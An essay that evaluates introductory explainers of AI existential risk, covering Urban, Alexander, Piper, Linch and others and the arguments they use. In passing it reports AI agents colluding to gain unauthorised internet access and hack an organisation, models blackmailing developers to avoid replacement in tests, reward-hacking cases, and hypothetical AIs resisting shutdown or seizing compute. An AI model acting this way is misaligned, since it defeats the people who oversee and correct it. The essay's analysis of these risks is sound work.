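# Choosing the best single introductory explainer to send newcomers to AI risk

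## What must a first explainer of AI risk do, and for whom?

An explainer is a short, self-contained piece that introduces a subject to someone who knows nothing about it. Explainers of AI risk cover the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People who take that possibility seriously are often asked for one thing to read by a friend, colleague or official who has heard about the worry. The best-known choices are Tim Urban's "The AI Revolution" (2015), on the blog Wait But Why, Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), and Kelsey Piper's "The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity" (2018), in the online magazine Vox. All three are older than ChatGPT, and people disagree about whether any of them is still the right one to send.

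A newcomer here is anyone who has not met the arguments about AI risk, however much else they know. Even a professor of machine learning can be one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the central ideas in the case for concern.

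### The argument an explainer has to carry

The case for AI risk comes in many versions. Without the detail, it runs like this:

1. Companies are trying to build AI that surpasses people at nearly everything.
2. They train such systems instead of designing them line by line.
3. A trained system may end up with goals that nobody intended.
4. Most goals give a system reasons to stay running and to gain power.
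5. A system far more capable than people could prevail over them.

Linch's *The simplest case for AI catastrophe* (2026) points out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta AI have all said openly that they want to build human-level or superhuman AI. Explainers usually introduce some vocabulary at this point. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, fast if it takes days or weeks and slow if it takes decades. A fast takeoff would probably need AI that builds better AI, which the leading companies also want. *So where's this AI thing going?*, a public introduction from 2026, reports that OpenAI has set a target of March 2028 for AI that can replace its human researchers.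 But the argument does not need a fast takeoff, and an explainer that relies on one gives the newcomer an extra claim to accept.

Training surprises people who think of AI as ordinary software. A programmer writes out what an ordinary program does in each case, but a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as an artificial neural network, in effect a huge set of adjustable numbers. Training on enormous amounts of text adjusts the numbers until the network predicts well which words follow which, and further training then rewards the kinds of answer its makers want. The makers can watch what the system does, but they cannot simply look up what it is aiming at. *So where's this AI thing going?* compares this to punishing a child or a dog, which stops the bad behaviour while somebody is watching but may not remove the wish behind it.

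Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the wider argument about AI risk, collects some small failures of alignment in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). In one, researchers rewarded the wrong thing. They rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys. Its reward worked well enough in training, but the agent learned the wrong goal and came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

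Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give a system the same reasons to stay running and gain resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) repeats computer scientist Stuart Russell's stock example that a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Resources and information also help with nearly any project, and writers on the subject tend to count all of these as power.

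A commenter under Alexander's FAQ compared the outcome of a conflict between humans and AI to chess, where unaided humans lost to computers about 25 years ago. An explainer should also cover how people would come to harm, because newcomers tend to imagine robots that hate them. Linch's *The simplest case for AI catastrophe* describes two routes that don't require hatred. An AI might disable humanity in advance so that people couldn't interfere or build a rival, or people might die as a side effect of its other activities.

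The chess comparison drew an obvious retort in the same thread: people will lose if the relationship is adversarial, but somebody still has to show that it will be. Most serious scepticism is about that step. The companies' aims and training methods are on record, although some critics doubt that the companies will succeed, and a few philosophers deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe. Thorstad grants that systems will be misaligned to some degree, since one that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count. But the argument requires systems so badly misaligned that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to achieve their goals, and Thorstad thinks that modern language models understand morality too well for anyone to assume this. When Thorstad gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, it answered that it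 would not infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research.

A chatbot's answer is good evidence that it knows what people think is wrong, but weaker evidence about what an agent with tools will do. *So where's this AI thing going?* mentions a 2026 incident in which about a thousand AI agents secretly worked together to get unauthorised internet access and hack another organisation to cheat at a task. They did little damage, and Thorstad could fairly reply that this is a long way from catastrophe. The survey of AI experts found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. A reader in the tool camp will probably balk at the claim about unintended goals, so an explainer needs to support that claim most thoroughly.

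### Four standards and one sentence

People who argue about explainers mostly judge them by accessibility, accuracy, tone and whether they are up to date.

An explainer's accessibility depends on its length and jargon. Linch (2026) reviewed earlier introductions and found too many stray details, overcomplicated analogies, replies to debates that only insiders follow, remarks on how the author differs from other authors, a science-fiction tone, and insider language. The list is useful, but these faults are hard to avoid. Linch admits to keeping some of the details and jargon, and the piece, planned at 1,000 to 1,200 words, came out at about 2,500.

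To be accurate, an explainer has to get its level of uncertainty right as well as its facts. Linch deliberately cut many of the hedges that come naturally in Linch's other writing, thinking readers would enjoy the piece more. One sceptical commenter still praised it for concluding that AI "can" end badly rather than that it "will".

On tone, a note accompanying *So where's this AI thing going?* describes its approach as "bitter medicine with just a little sugar", on the grounds that vague writers sound like liars. AISafety.info, a volunteer question-and-answer site that has tried to write a single article for everyone, asked in its *Community Feedback Request* for help with introductions that were meant to be frank, concise and non-combative. Explainers also become dated. According to an editor's note, the *Superintelligence FAQ* is several years out of date and doesn't cover systems like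 GPT-4, but is still a solid layman's introduction.

It is hard to do well on all of these at once. The sentence "AI will want to survive" is short, memorable and free of jargon, but it misstates the claim in three ways. "AI" includes every chatbot and spam filter, though the claim is only about agents, which are systems that act in the world to bring something about. "Want to survive" suggests a fear of death rather than staying on as a means to some other end. The most serious problem is "will", because it turns a reason into a prediction.

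Thorstad separates three claims that the short sentence combines: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent would pursue power, and that it would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. The first does not establish the others. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An AI system might likewise have goals that outweigh the usefulness of power, but the worry is that it might not.

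Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea and defines it precisely. The model is an agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. To represent total ignorance of what the agent values, the model assigns those values at random, favouring no outcome in advance. A goal is convergent, roughly, if such an agent is more likely than not to pursue it. Tarsney concludes that the idea contains some truth, because power meets definitions of this kind, but also proves that no convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face. In many situations, then, the convergence result predicts nothing until we know what the agent values, though it predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

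An accurate version might read: "An AI system that plans towards goals in the world can reach most of the goals it might have more easily if it keeps running, so it has some reason to resist shutdown; whether it acts on that reason, and how far it goes, depends on what else it values." That is ten times as long as the original, and duller. A compromise would be: "An AI system with almost any task has a reason to keep running, since it cannot finish the task once someone turns it off." This 24-word version keeps the mechanism without predicting what the system will do, and it sounds less dramatic.

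A writer in 2026 would want to update the sentence, and could add that models have blackmailed developers to avoid being replaced in some laboratory tests. This would make the point more vivid, but it would also bring back the problem of accuracy, because the reader would need to know what the tests were like. The 24-word version leaves out little that matters to a friend who only wants to know why anybody is worried, but a philosopher will immediately ask what follows from having a reason.

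### Threads, lists and prizes

Much of the discussion about what to send newcomers has taken place on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and the Effective Altruism Forum, for people who try to work out how to do the most good. Posters have raised the question repeatedly. In *What is the best article to introduce someone to AI safety*, one asked for a single article for people who would never open Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, another described a long search for something short and quick to read, and settled on pages 137 to 149 of *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord. This poster was choosy because, they said, leaving out one piece of the problem can lead a listener to wildly different conclusions.

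More often the answer is a list. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, split its *Introductory resources on AI safety research* into popular and technical halves years ago. *Best introductory overviews of AGI safety* gives seventeen entries for a popular audience and five for AI researchers. One of the seventeen is "AGI Ruin", by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. A commenter objected that the second item in "AGI Ruin" goes straight to how an AI could kill everyone with tiny machines. The list's compiler mostly agreed but kept the entry because he had heard someone describe it as her first serious encounter with the arguments.

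AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety?* lists about ninety written introductions sorted by length, along with podcasts, courses, books and nine other lists. Its six top recommendations each take between ten minutes and six hours. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, published another such list, *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment*, as recently as 2025. These lists suit someone who has already decided to read around the subject, but not a friend who asked for one thing to read.

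In 2022 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, tried to buy better material, starting with a competition for short arguments. Entries were either paragraphs or one-liners of at most 25 words, addressed to policymakers, technology executives or machine-learning researchers. The rules forbade misleading entries, but some LessWrong readers still disliked paying for persuasion on one side of a question. The competition drew over 800 submissions, and 29 volunteers helped pick roughly the top tenth for publication.

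That August, the Center for AI Safety's *$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials* announced the results and a new scheme for longer work. The scheme offered up to ten prizes of $2,000 for explainers that someone could follow without having read a book or technical paper on AI safety, or anything on the two forums. Entries had to draw on several sources, and the organisers expected most winners to take under half an hour to read. The two main audiences were clever people who know nothing about machine learning and machine-learning researchers. A commenter calculated that a really good piece could take over 100 hours to write, which would put the pay below $20 an hour.

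It is hard to point to much that came of this. Oliver Z, one of the organisers, wrote in one comment that the Center was awarding bounties as it went along and would report in January, and in another that an unnamed competition had lost its funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The short arguments were always meant as raw material for other writers, and somebody who tried the winning collection on one newcomer thought it did not work very well alone. A pre-post study would be a more careful test. It asks people the same questions before and after they read something, but often has no comparison group to show how they would have answered without reading it.

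### One piece for everyone, or one for each reader

Some people want a single default explainer. In 2015, Ryan shared Urban's article in a forum post, *The AI Revolution*, and predicted that the article would be the go-to popular introduction for the next few years. The LessWrong user Raemon has used Alexander's FAQ this way, as a text that gives most of the explanation in a reasonable number of words. In *Outreach success*, Michael Tontchev hoped he had written one of the canonical introductions. A default saves senders from having to choose a text each time, and many people can work on improving and updating it.

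By 2023 Raemon was still sending the FAQ to laymen and wishing for something more recent. Another commenter called the lack of a newer one a red flag that people might be struggling to write a good case because the case is weak. That conclusion seems hasty, since plenty of newer expositions existed, as replies pointed out. One reply attributed the FAQ's appeal to Alexander's prose, which is hard to copy. Another said that what convinces people depends on the audience as well as the author, since readers have different objections.

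Vael Gates has studied how AI researchers respond to arguments about AI risk. In *What is the best article to introduce someone to AI safety*, Gates recommends different pieces for machine-learning researchers, the public and people already drawn to effective altruism. These groups differ in how sceptical they are at first, what kinds of evidence they trust and how strange a hypothesis they will consider. Gates's first choice for a somewhat sceptical machine-learning researcher was a fifteen-minute piece by Sam Bowman, who works in the field, though Gates advised stopping before the section about Bowman's new lab. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and Burns later found that machine-learning researchers did prefer technical pieces written for them.

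Raemon and Gates disagree less than they seem to. Raemon's default is for laymen, and Gates has also recommended one thing to newcomers in general, the first 23 minutes of a talk that, according to Gates (2022), was for computer scientists but that the public could follow too. The choice depends largely on whether the sender knows who will read the piece. Someone writing to a colleague can choose quickly, and Gates's three groups are a sensible place to start. Someone who puts a link on a public web page, or sends one to an official who will forward it to the whole office, can't match the piece to the reader and needs a default, whatever its faults.

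## How well do the three best-known explainers hold up?

Tim Urban's "The AI Revolution" takes about an hour and a half to read. Its two posts run to 23,532 words, according to an admiring reader on Product Hunt who wrote a shorter version. The Center for AI Safety wanted its bounty-winners to take under half an hour, about a third of that time. Many people have read Urban despite the length. By the time Y Combinator (2018), a company that invests in start-ups, interviewed him for its podcast, people had read his posts on AI, Elon Musk and the Fermi paradox millions of times.

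### Urban's time traveller and handwriting machine

The first post, which Gizmodo Australia reprinted, opens by imagining a man from 1750 brought to 2015, where the modern world shocks him so badly that he might die. Urban argues that to shock someone else as badly in 1750, the man would have to fetch a person from about 12,000 BC, because someone from 1500 would find 1750 surprising but bearable. That much progress took over 100,000 years among hunter-gatherers, about 12,000 years after farming began, and only a couple of centuries since the Industrial Revolution. Urban takes this pattern of acceleration from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and suggests that the next such change might take only a couple of decades.

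This is an entertaining way to introduce the topic, but it is only loosely connected to AI. Technological progress in general could speed up without anyone building AGI, and several economists think it has been slowing down.

The second post, on Wait But Why (2015), covers expert surveys and then Kurzweil's hopes for an end to ageing and death. Urban introduces the dangers only about two-thirds of the way through the whole text, with a story. A small start-up called Robotica builds Turry, a machine that practises writing "We love our customers" on cards. It is programmed to write and test as many notes as it can, as quickly as it can. The engineers break a company rule and connect it to the internet for an hour so it can learn slang. A month later everyone on Earth chokes to death, and Turry then covers the planet with neat stacks of notes.

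Urban explains why only afterward. Turry never hated anyone, but people could have switched it off or changed its goal, and their atoms were useful. Urban compares this to getting a haircut, which people don't do out of hostility to hair. The order works well because the reader already wants to know what happened, and the answer is instrumental convergence.

The most outdated part of the Turry story is its account of where Turry's goal comes from. Urban writes that an AI system's motivation is "whatever we programmed its motivation to be". That makes the danger look like the result of a careless instruction, which a more careful programmer could avoid. Nobody writes a goal into a modern language model this way, so a newcomer who learns about the problem from Turry will miss the claim that sceptics most often dispute, which is that training can lead to unintended goals.

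### Muehlhauser's corrections

Soon after Urban's posts appeared, Luke Muehlhauser carefully checked about thirty passages in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015). He broadly agreed with Urban but corrected details. At the time, Muehlhauser worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to study alignment.

Urban's plainest error was to write that scientists had just emulated the brain of a 1mm flatworm, which has 302 neurons. Muehlhauser's entire reply was "No we haven't." Urban may have been thinking of a robot that Wei (2014) had described three weeks earlier in *First digital animal*. Its software had as many cells as a nematode worm's brain, with the same connections between them, and drove a plastic body on two wheels. But a wiring diagram leaves out how strongly each cell affects the next, so copying one falls well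 short of emulating a brain. Urban also used the claim to suggest that an ant might come next, and then a mouse. Somebody seems to have tried to correct the passage in the Gizmodo Australia reprint, which has "we've not yet just recently been able to emulate" the worm but still introduces the ant with "now that we've conquered the tiny worm brain".

Urban also vouched for Kurzweil's record as a forecaster, linking to an article that put it at 86% correct. Kurzweil gave himself that score in 2010, and independent graders scored him much lower. Muehlhauser still guessed that the record was fairly impressive, but it can't be compared with anyone else's because no other futurist has written down so many specific predictions over several decades. At least one of those predictions, his 2029 date for AGI, looks better now than it did in 2015, when it sounded eccentric to many people. It is only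 a year after OpenAI's target for AI that can replace its human researchers.

Urban used a median estimate of 2040 for AGI, which pooled several surveys, including some of people who mostly weren't AI scientists. Muehlhauser preferred the survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median was 2050, though he admitted that the difference was small. Urban's date of 2060 for superintelligence is shakier. The experts gave a 10% chance of getting from AGI to superintelligence within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Urban guessed from those figures that they would have given a 50% chance within twenty years, and added twenty years to 2040.

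Muehlhauser's complaint about the word "Friendly" is more than a quibble. Urban wrote that Turry started as Friendly AI and then "turned Unfriendly", but in the vocabulary of the time, an AI that becomes harmful once it is powerful was never Friendly. A reader who thinks that AI can turn will watch for the moment when it does, but if the goal was wrong all along, good behaviour while the system is weak is very little evidence that it is safe. Urban does say later that Turry "just kept doing her thing", but the misleading sentence is still there.

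The most important correction comes at the end. Urban had suggested that developers would get AI working first and expect to fix its goals later. Muehlhauser doubted that most designs could be made safe later, whatever their goals, and illustrated this with a story about Bruce, a security expert who has three years to make Microsoft Windows impossible to hack, or the Earth will be destroyed. Bruce says it can't be done, because Microsoft designed Windows to be cheap, flexible and easy to use, and nobody can add security at the last minute. But other teams have spent decades on a system designed for security from the start, and Bruce can add the missing features to that. MIRI saw itself as one of these other teams, and Muehlhauser ended by appealing for mathematicians to apply for jobs there.

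In 2017 Muehlhauser added a note that this view is contentious, and it still is. AI companies have largely done what he warned against, shaping a model's behaviour only after most of its training. The results are much better than the story of Bruce would suggest, though far from reliable. Nobody knows whether the approach will work on systems more capable than their makers. An explainer should still include the point, because "they'll fix it before they release it" is one of the first things a newcomer is likely to say.

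Some of Muehlhauser's other corrections are now out of date. He expected machine translation to remain worse than a mid-level human translator for at least ten more years, which looks wrong for widely spoken languages. He wrote that almost nobody was working on AI that improves itself, but this is now a stated aim of leading companies. He also thought artificial neural networks were a poor example of the insights AGI would need, but today's most capable systems are neural networks, so Urban's passing mention of them has held up better than Muehlhauser's objection. Both thought advanced AI projects would be hard to monitor, Urban because he thought they needed little money, but the leading projects need enormous data centres.

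Urban's stated goal was to get readers to join one of the expert camps, even the totally uncertain one, and getting the number of neurons wrong doesn't interfere with that. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, commented under the reply that the posts "got much closer than almost anything" else he had seen for the same audience. The competition in 2015 was mostly films and newspaper stories about killer robots, while Urban firmly tells readers that nobody serious is worried about AI turning evil. Guan (2015) called the series "a perfect primer for the layperson" in *Wait But Why*, a notice for the Future of Life Institute. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, includes the first post in its audio series of readings.

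But a reader who already suspects that AI risk is science fiction could find enough in Urban's posts to stop reading. Urban promises that everything in them is "real science", then describes an AI that becomes 170,000 times more intelligent than a human in 90 minutes, without saying what the number measures. He concedes that Kurzweil "sounds fully like a crackpot". He insists that nobody can know what a superintelligence will do, but a few thousand words later he explains what one would logically do. Someone who looks up the worm will also wonder what else is wrong.

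### Alexander's questions and answers

Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* is about 8,000 words long, a third of the length of Urban's posts. Alexander loosely adapted it from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but most of the headings are objections that a reader might make at that point, such as that AI risk sounds like science fiction, that an AI is only a program in a computer, or that we could turn it off. Alexander takes these objections seriously, and readers can skip any that don't trouble them.

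Alexander uses lions to explain why intelligence matters. They are bigger, stronger and faster than people, but people keep them in zoos and hunt them for sport. He then raises the obvious objection that a pack of lions would kill a lone, unarmed human, and answers that a superintelligence wouldn't be alone, because it would have all of human civilisation to work with. His examples are Hitler, who took over much of a continent largely through persuasion, and the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who made a fortune by posting a design on an internet forum. Neither was superintelligent. The analogy shows how AI could win a conflict with people, but it doesn't explain why there would be one.

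Alexander illustrates instrumental convergence with a superintelligence told to calculate as many digits of pi as it can in a year. Its own computer can manage a trillion. A supercomputer two hundred times faster could manage about two hundred trillion, so it is worth spending a month trying to seize that machine, even at some risk of failure. The system would calculate none if someone turned it off, so it also has a reason to prevent that. This is probably the clearest account of instrumental convergence in the three explainers, because readers can check the arithmetic.

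The example works only if the system already has the goal of calculating digits of pi. One commenter had come to the FAQ from a longer series of posts arguing that agency is a set of abilities that must develop in training and won't appear just because a system is intelligent. By comparison, the commenter wrote, the FAQ "doesn't really touch the question of agency at all". The criticism is fair, because although Alexander argues carefully that a system could understand what people meant and still not care, he takes it for granted that the system has a goal and pursues it without limit.

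Another commenter doubted that an AI would ever treat "cure cancer" as an instruction to launch nuclear missiles, as in one of Alexander's examples, because the two mean such different things. Somebody replied that the early warnings assumed AI would learn only by trial and error for rewards, without learning language first. Companies now train their systems on language and then use a good deal of trial and error, so the warnings still apply in part, but Alexander's examples don't show how.

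### Ninety days

A large part of the FAQ is about takeoff, and its most striking passage describes an AI that makes breakthroughs in AI research. At first it makes forty a year, or one every nine days. Each breakthrough makes it about 10% faster at reaching the next. In Alexander's example, the AI starts on 1 January and is making a breakthrough every second by late on 29 March.

The dates Alexander gives for the early breakthroughs fit a simple rule, in which each gap is a tenth shorter than the last. The gaps are then 9 days, 8.1 days, 7.29 days and so on. There are infinitely many of them, but they shrink fast enough to have a finite total:

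9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = 9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90 days

The gap between breakthroughs drops below one second after about 130 of them, with around ten seconds of the ninety days left, so Alexander's date is off by only a day or two. If "10% faster" means the AI does 10% more work per day, each gap is the previous one divided by 1.1, and the total is 99 days. Either way, the AI makes infinitely many breakthroughs by a particular date in spring. Alexander calls this growth exponential, but it is faster, since exponential growth never becomes infinite on any date.

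All of this depends on every breakthrough giving the same proportional gain. If each one instead adds a tenth of the AI's *original* speed, the gaps still shrink, to 8.2 days and then 7.5, but their total grows without limit. The AI makes about 540 breakthroughs in the first year and is making one every four hours by the end of it. That is still alarming, but progress never becomes infinite.

A minimum time per breakthrough changes the result more. If each one takes at least a day, perhaps because the AI has to run an experiment or train a new model, the gaps between breakthroughs stop shrinking after about 80 days. From then on the AI makes one breakthrough a day, for a total of about 300 in the year. Muehlhauser raised the same problem with Urban's 90 minutes, pointing out that learning sometimes requires waiting for a slow process in the world.

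Alexander presents the cycle as one possibility among several and says it would stop at some physical limit. The passage shows how feedback can grow out of control. But a newcomer will probably remember the date in March, which follows directly from the assumptions.

Alexander also makes some smaller mistakes. He describes a petaflop as a trillion operations per second, but it is a quadrillion, as a commenter noticed. In his example of exponential growth, 100 colonists on Mars double in number every twenty years until they reach the planet's limit of 10 billion. He says this takes 464 years, but it would take about 530. This error doesn't affect his point that exponential trends leave little time at the end.

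The FAQ's age is a bigger problem. One of its first questions begins "AIs aren't as smart as rats", which a newcomer with a chatbot on their phone would no longer say. Alexander answers that no AI can pass a first-grade reading test, and a few lines later an editor notes that GPT-4 beat 89% of people on the bar exam. Alexander also spends several paragraphs on whether researchers could keep a superintelligence in a sealed cave, but companies now connect their best models to the internet and sell access to them. The editor's warning at the top is honest but a poor start for a sceptic. Ten months after Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, wished for a newer piece, someone asked in the same thread whether a better one had appeared.

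### Piper's nine questions

Kelsey Piper's Vox article also answers a series of questions, nine in all, a format familiar from online news. It isn't especially short, since the first five answers take about 3,500 words. A blog reposted the original text the month it came out (TheWAY, 2018, *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*).

Piper begins with existing AI. A system that predicts which convicts will reoffend learns from the records of a biased justice system, so its predictions are biased too. Piper quotes Rosie Campbell, of an AI research centre at Berkeley, who sees such cases as small examples of the larger worry, because what people tell a system to do differs from what they want. Piper takes more examples from a list by Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind. In one, researchers wanted simulated creatures to learn to jump. They measured how high the creatures'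 feet rose off the ground, and the creatures grew into tall poles and did flips.

These cases give a newcomer evidence, which Turry and the digits of pi can't provide. They also correctly locate the problem in the goal a system learns in training, which Piper explains may not be the outcome its makers wanted. That is close to how researchers describe the danger today, though Piper was writing four years before ChatGPT.

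Piper is less careful when the article moves on to power. Piper writes that goal-driven systems will work to preserve themselves and gather resources, and that they "already do that" in the form of "weird glitches in games". But the glitches in the article are all cases of a system exploiting a bug or a badly chosen measure, and none shows a system protecting itself. In Piper's main disaster scenario, an AI wipes out humanity so that it can use all the world's computers to estimate a number. This is Alexander's example with a biological weapon added, and a reader who found the poles convincing may not see how they lead to this disaster.

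A commenter on Alexander's FAQ asked him to address why very smart people in high places say AI risk is not a problem. Piper answers this question more fully than either of the other two explainers. She says that experts have reached no consensus, and cites both an article by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni denying that experts see superintelligence as a threat and a reply from Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe. She also reports that Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, thought the danger unlikely and distant but still wanted people to work on precautions.

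This kind of reporting is much of what a mainstream outlet adds. Its other advantage is name recognition. An official can forward a Vox article without explaining what Wait But Why or LessWrong is, and readers seem to give more weight to outlets they trust. However, Vox sometimes asks people to subscribe before they can finish an article.

Piper's picture of AI is more recent than Urban's. In 2015 Urban called it "spectacularly difficult" to build a computer that can tell a dog from a cat. Piper makes the same contrast between easy and hard tasks, but adds that recognising a dog was hard "until very recently". Much of the rest of Piper's picture has also dated. Piper wrote that nobody knew how to design a system that reads a book and retains an understanding of the concepts, which chatbots now appear to do routinely. The estimate that about 50 people in the world worked full-time on technical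 AI safety is also long out of date. An editor could quickly replace most of these facts, but updating Urban or Alexander would mean changing the examples their arguments depend on.

Vox seems to have revised the article at least once. The introduction's "catastrophic threat" became a "catastrophic danger", the wording that ArtsJournal's *Should You Be Afraid Of AI?* quotes from Vox. In the 2018 copy, Piper also reports a belief among researchers that careless use of advanced AI "could end all life on earth". In a later version, it "could permanently cut off human civilization from a good future". The later sentence is more accurate, since most of the arguments concern humanity and not every living thing, and it covers a permanent loss of control as well as extinction. It is also vaguer, and a newcomer could easily miss that it includes everybody dying.

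## What do the newer explainers do differently?

The most obvious replacement for these three is an introduction by AISafety.info that takes 16 minutes to read. The team wrote it for people who have time for only one article. It is one of the frank, concise and non-combative introductions that the team set out to write for a general audience.

*A case for AI safety* starts with AI overtaking people at chess, Go, object recognition and the bar exam. It then describes companies spending billions to build AGI, which their leaders think could arrive "before you next need to renew your passport". It also explains what it means for a machine to have a goal, which Alexander took for granted. A machine has a goal if it keeps working towards the same outcome in different situations, as a chess program works towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. The example of a goal going wrong is a real experiment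 in which researchers trained an AI to get a high score in a boat-racing game. They expected it to win races, but it learned to go round in a loop collecting power-ups.

After that the introduction returns to thought experiments. A superintelligence whose only goal is to keep its owner supplied with coffee buys land, tries to control the weather and stops anyone from turning it off. As with Turry, a reader may conclude that somebody just gave the machine a silly goal. In a later example, a system for reducing global conflict gradually takes control of armies and banks, and each step looks sensible. This example works better because a government might really ask for such a system.

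The tone also becomes more certain as the piece goes on. In the subtitle, AI "could lead to human extinction", but by the later sections extinction is the most likely result of deploying a misaligned superintelligence, and defeat is inevitable. The piece covers disagreement in one sentence, which mentions that some people expect AGI to take many decades and others think we can control it like any other technology.

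### Too long to finish

A commenter called Chris described the main difficulty with any introductory explainer, which is that people have many different objections. An article that answers them all is too long for anyone to finish, but one that leaves some out won't persuade the readers who hold them.

Chris recommended collapsible sections, which show only a heading until the reader clicks on it. Readers can see from the heading that an answer exists, and they are more likely to notice it than a footnote. But a very short hidden section looks odd, and Chris thought that heavy folding would put off an ordinary audience. Many people also open every section they see, so folding doesn't shorten the article for them. It doesn't help with a printout or an audio version either. Chris made these suggestions without having had time to read the introductions.

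AISafety.info has also split the material up. Its longer introduction has 14 articles of three to five minutes each. Reading them all takes about an hour, but a sender can link to just the one that deals with a friend's objection. A single text that answers objections is usually much longer than one of these articles. *Deadly by Default*, by homosabiens, is about 8,000 words long, the same as Alexander's FAQ. It answers the objection that today's AI isn't powerful enough to threaten anybody by saying that today's systems may compare with tomorrow's as the Wright brothers' plane compares with an F-35 fighter.

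Linch (2026) tried a more ambitious solution, dealing with objections so subtly that readers wouldn't notice. Linch managed this for a few common objections but found it too hard to do for all of them.

### Linch's four steps

Linch (2026), in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, argues as follows:

1. The largest technology companies are building AI that will beat people at almost every task that matters to an economy or an army.
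2. Many of these systems will pursue goals in the world, and won't just recognise patterns.
3. Nobody can specify what they will want or verify what they will do. Their makers can only grow them, shape them and hope.
4. This can end very badly.

To support the first step, Linch points out that forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2022 the median AI researcher did not expect AI to be able to write simple Python functions until 2027, but by December 2024 AI was writing between 11% and 31% of new Python code.

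The second step is the most useful addition, because many newcomers picture future AI as a cleverer chatbot. Linch responds with a mostly economic argument. A factory owner would pay for excellent advice on running the factory, but more for an AI that ran it. Readers can judge this argument without knowing anything about AI.

On the third step, Linch describes a model trained only to predict text. If someone asks it for help with their taxes, it may well reply with an insult, since people online often do. Companies then train it to be helpful, but Linch expects that training to become less reliable as systems meet situations unlike those in their training and learn to recognise when someone is testing them.

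Linch then asks readers whether any of this seems implausible, and whether they find it comforting, before explaining how anyone might die. Urban did the reverse, describing everyone's death first and explaining it later. Linch's order suits a sceptical reader better, because someone who rejects the disaster scenario has already considered the reasons for worry.

*The simplest case for AI catastrophe* avoids only some of the six faults that Linch, its author, found in earlier introductions. Linch acknowledges that it still spends some time answering insiders' objections and still contains stray details and jargon. Linch kept the details, which include bats that died in the first Gulf War, because the piece wasn't entertaining without them. Some science fiction also remains, such as the suggestion that AI might want to remove the atmosphere so that data centres run more efficiently. In the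 comments, Linch agreed that a piece by someone called Reardon was in one important sense simpler, and hoped that somebody would rewrite Reardon's piece without the in-group jargon.

### A news report and a comic

Piper wrote a second Vox article, "AI experts are increasingly afraid of what they're creating", in late 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out. It covers what AI could already do more fully than the 2018 article, and it includes a short history of the field. Piper quotes the programmer John Carmack, who announced his AI company with the slogan "AGI or bust, by way of Mad Science!", and replies that this particular mad science might kill us all.

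JakubK, in *New AI risk intro from Vox*, called Piper's Vox article one of the best introductions for people unfamiliar with AI and thought its reply to Carmack conveyed urgency without sounding alarmist, but also had some criticisms. Piper borrows an example from Stuart Russell, about a system with *n* variables and a goal that depends on only *k* of them, to show that the system will often push whatever its makers left out of the goal to extremes. The algebra will lose many readers. Piper also reports that 48% of researchers in a survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. JakubK added that 25% of them put the chance at zero. Both figures belong in an explainer, and the second would have added only a few words.

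Piper has since reviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for The Argument, an online magazine. One reader wanted to send the review to friends who would find Yudkowsky off-putting, but complained that it was behind a paywall. The magazine then made the review free.

Nicky Case makes almost no attempt at brevity in "AI Safety for Fleshy Humans", which was made with Hack Club, a community of teenage programmers, and published in three parts between May 2024 and December 2025. It has comics about a robot catboy maid, flashcards, and notes that expand when clicked, much as Chris recommended. Case covers people misusing AI as well as AI acting on its own, and begins with common misconceptions, such as that AI must become conscious to be dangerous, pointing out that a nuclear bomb isn't conscious either. A teenager who would never finish an essay might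 well read this, but the catboy comics would probably deter an official from forwarding it.

Case presents the history of AI as a swing from logic to intuition: early programs played chess but couldn't recognise a cat, while later ones recognised cats but reasoned badly. In a long LessWrong comment on *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans*, one reader praised the explainer but objected that this contrast mixes up several different problems. The reader also thought the flashcards were a distraction, because they help people memorise terms when a newcomer is trying to decide whether the risk is real.

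Some of Case's evidence went out of date before the series was finished. In May 2024, Case illustrated AI's poor logic with image generators that couldn't reliably arrange four objects. By December 2025 they could, so Case planned to use a chessboard in its starting position instead. The generators could draw that too, and Case added a note that the section was now false.

### An explainer from the head of an AI company

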